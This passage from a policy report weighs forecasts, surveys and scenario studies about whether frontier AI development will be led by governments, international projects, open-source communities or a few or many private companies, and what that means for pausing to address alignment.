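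The participants thought a government would have to rely on private talent if AIR-10 came within a few years, and could develop it in-house only if it came later. Extending the question to 2050 might therefore raise the share for a government lab, but IAPS chose the shorter period because it is more useful to policymakers and easier to forecast.

### International projects and open-weight models

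There are even fewer numbers for the other development models. In June 2026, the forecasts listed on Metaculus gave a 5% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty limiting AGI before 2030. That was before the two countries announced their AI dialogue in September and company leaders began to call for slower development, so the figure may be higher now. The 5% figure is at the bottom of the 5–20% range that *AI 2040* gives for something like its plan, although that plan could begin without a formal treaty or after 2030.

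A treaty would limit AI development but not necessarily create a shared project. None of these forecasts covers a shared project directly, though some versions would fall within the workshop's 34%. IAPS could count an international project as US government-led if the United States led it and kept the power to start and stop training, as in Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", but might not if other members could block a training run.

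Metaculus users gave the open-source community a 5% chance of developing the first transformative AI. This forecast is weak evidence of how widely AI will spread, because a company could build the first system and release its weights a year later, or competitors could copy the system. Open-weight models are more likely to affect what happens after the first system exists than who builds it.

### Scenario studies

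Several organisations describe possible futures for AI without saying how likely each one is. These scenarios are useful mainly for showing which differences the organisations consider important.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes four scenarios for AI development. In one, countries build the ability to halt AI development and then halt it. The others are an American national project that races to superintelligence, light regulation of private companies, and a standoff in which countries sabotage each other's projects. The scenarios differ mainly in how governments behave. The number of companies matters only under light regulation, and it isn't the defining feature of that scenario.

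*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios that vary in how fast AI advances and how concentrated its development is. It also warns that power may gather among chip suppliers and data centre owners as well as model developers. Counting projects may therefore understate how concentrated power is. If ten companies trained frontier models on chips rented from the same two suppliers, those suppliers might be able to decide which company got ahead.

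The British government's Office for Science also has five scenarios, published in June 2026. It expects the frontier to stay concentrated towards 2030 but doesn't give a probability.

Giving each scenario in a set an equal chance would be wrong, because authors choose scenarios that differ from each other and raise useful questions for planners. A set may include an unlikely future on purpose and leave out several likely ones that resemble each other. If three studies all include a government project, that shows their authors think governments should prepare for one, not that it is likely.

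Scenarios can still improve forecasts by helping forecasters choose what to ask. The workshop covered government leadership in detail but not concentration among private companies, which is a central difference among the British and CFG scenarios. Greenblatt's plans don't fill this gap either, because they sort futures by political will, and the same plan could involve one company or five.

### Few companies or many

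The closest thing to a forecast of how many developers there will be is a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign-policy think tank. CFR surveyed its members and partner institutes between April and June 2026 and received 362 responses. Respondents moved a slider between 0, where two or three actors can build frontier AI in 2035, and 100, where dozens can (Brandt and Segal, *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*).

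In a CFR survey of experts, 46% expected AI to stay concentrated and 54% expected it to spread. Most chose a position well towards one end of the slider, and only 10% chose one between 40 and 60. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, think this probably reflects two views of how AI will develop. One is that more compute and data will keep producing better AI, so the frontier will stay too expensive for most developers. The other is that better algorithms or chips will make frontier AI much cheaper.

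Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over. Of those who gave a location, 84% were in North America. Only 39% of respondents considered themselves familiar with AI's technical development. This matters because the disagreement is partly about whether training costs will fall, and many foreign-policy specialists have no particular reason to know that.

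More than 60% of respondents thought that either a serious accident or the nationalisation of a frontier lab would concentrate AI development. More than 65% thought that either a major open-source frontier model or a group of developing countries pooling their compute would spread it. Fifty-three percent thought that a conflict between the United States and China would concentrate it, and 43% thought that a binding treaty would, perhaps because they imagined a treaty like those that limit which countries have nuclear weapons. *AI 2040* describes an agreement with the opposite effect, in which published research lets more companies reach the frontier.

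The survey's 46% is a share of people, not a probability, so dividing the workshop's 66% in the same proportions, about 30% for few companies and 36% for many, would be unreliable. The respondents were also counting states and companies worldwide in 2035. If a company builds AIR-10 in 2028, dozens of others might have caught up by 2035, and the respondents who expected AI to spread would be right. But the number that matters for alignment is how many rivals the first company had while it was deciding whether to pause.

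The slider also has no obvious position for someone who expects the present situation to continue. In September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (2023) expected about six frontier labs by the end of that year, which is more than two or three and far fewer than dozens.

As of June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 50% chance that no more than one new leading lab will emerge before 2030, a 33% chance of two or three, and a 12% chance of four or five. This suggests that most forecasters don't expect many new leading labs. The total number will also depend on whether existing labs merge, run out of money or fall behind. For example, if there were six leading labs and two more emerged, there would be eight if none dropped out, but only four if four did.

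A future workshop could address the alignment problem better by asking participants how many other developers would have an AIR-10 within six months if a private company built the first one. An answer of zero would mean that the leader probably has time for a pause like the one in Greenblatt's Plan C, and four would mean a close race. Asking the same participants to assume that AIR-10 arrives in 2028, and then in 2034, would show how much their answers depend on the date.
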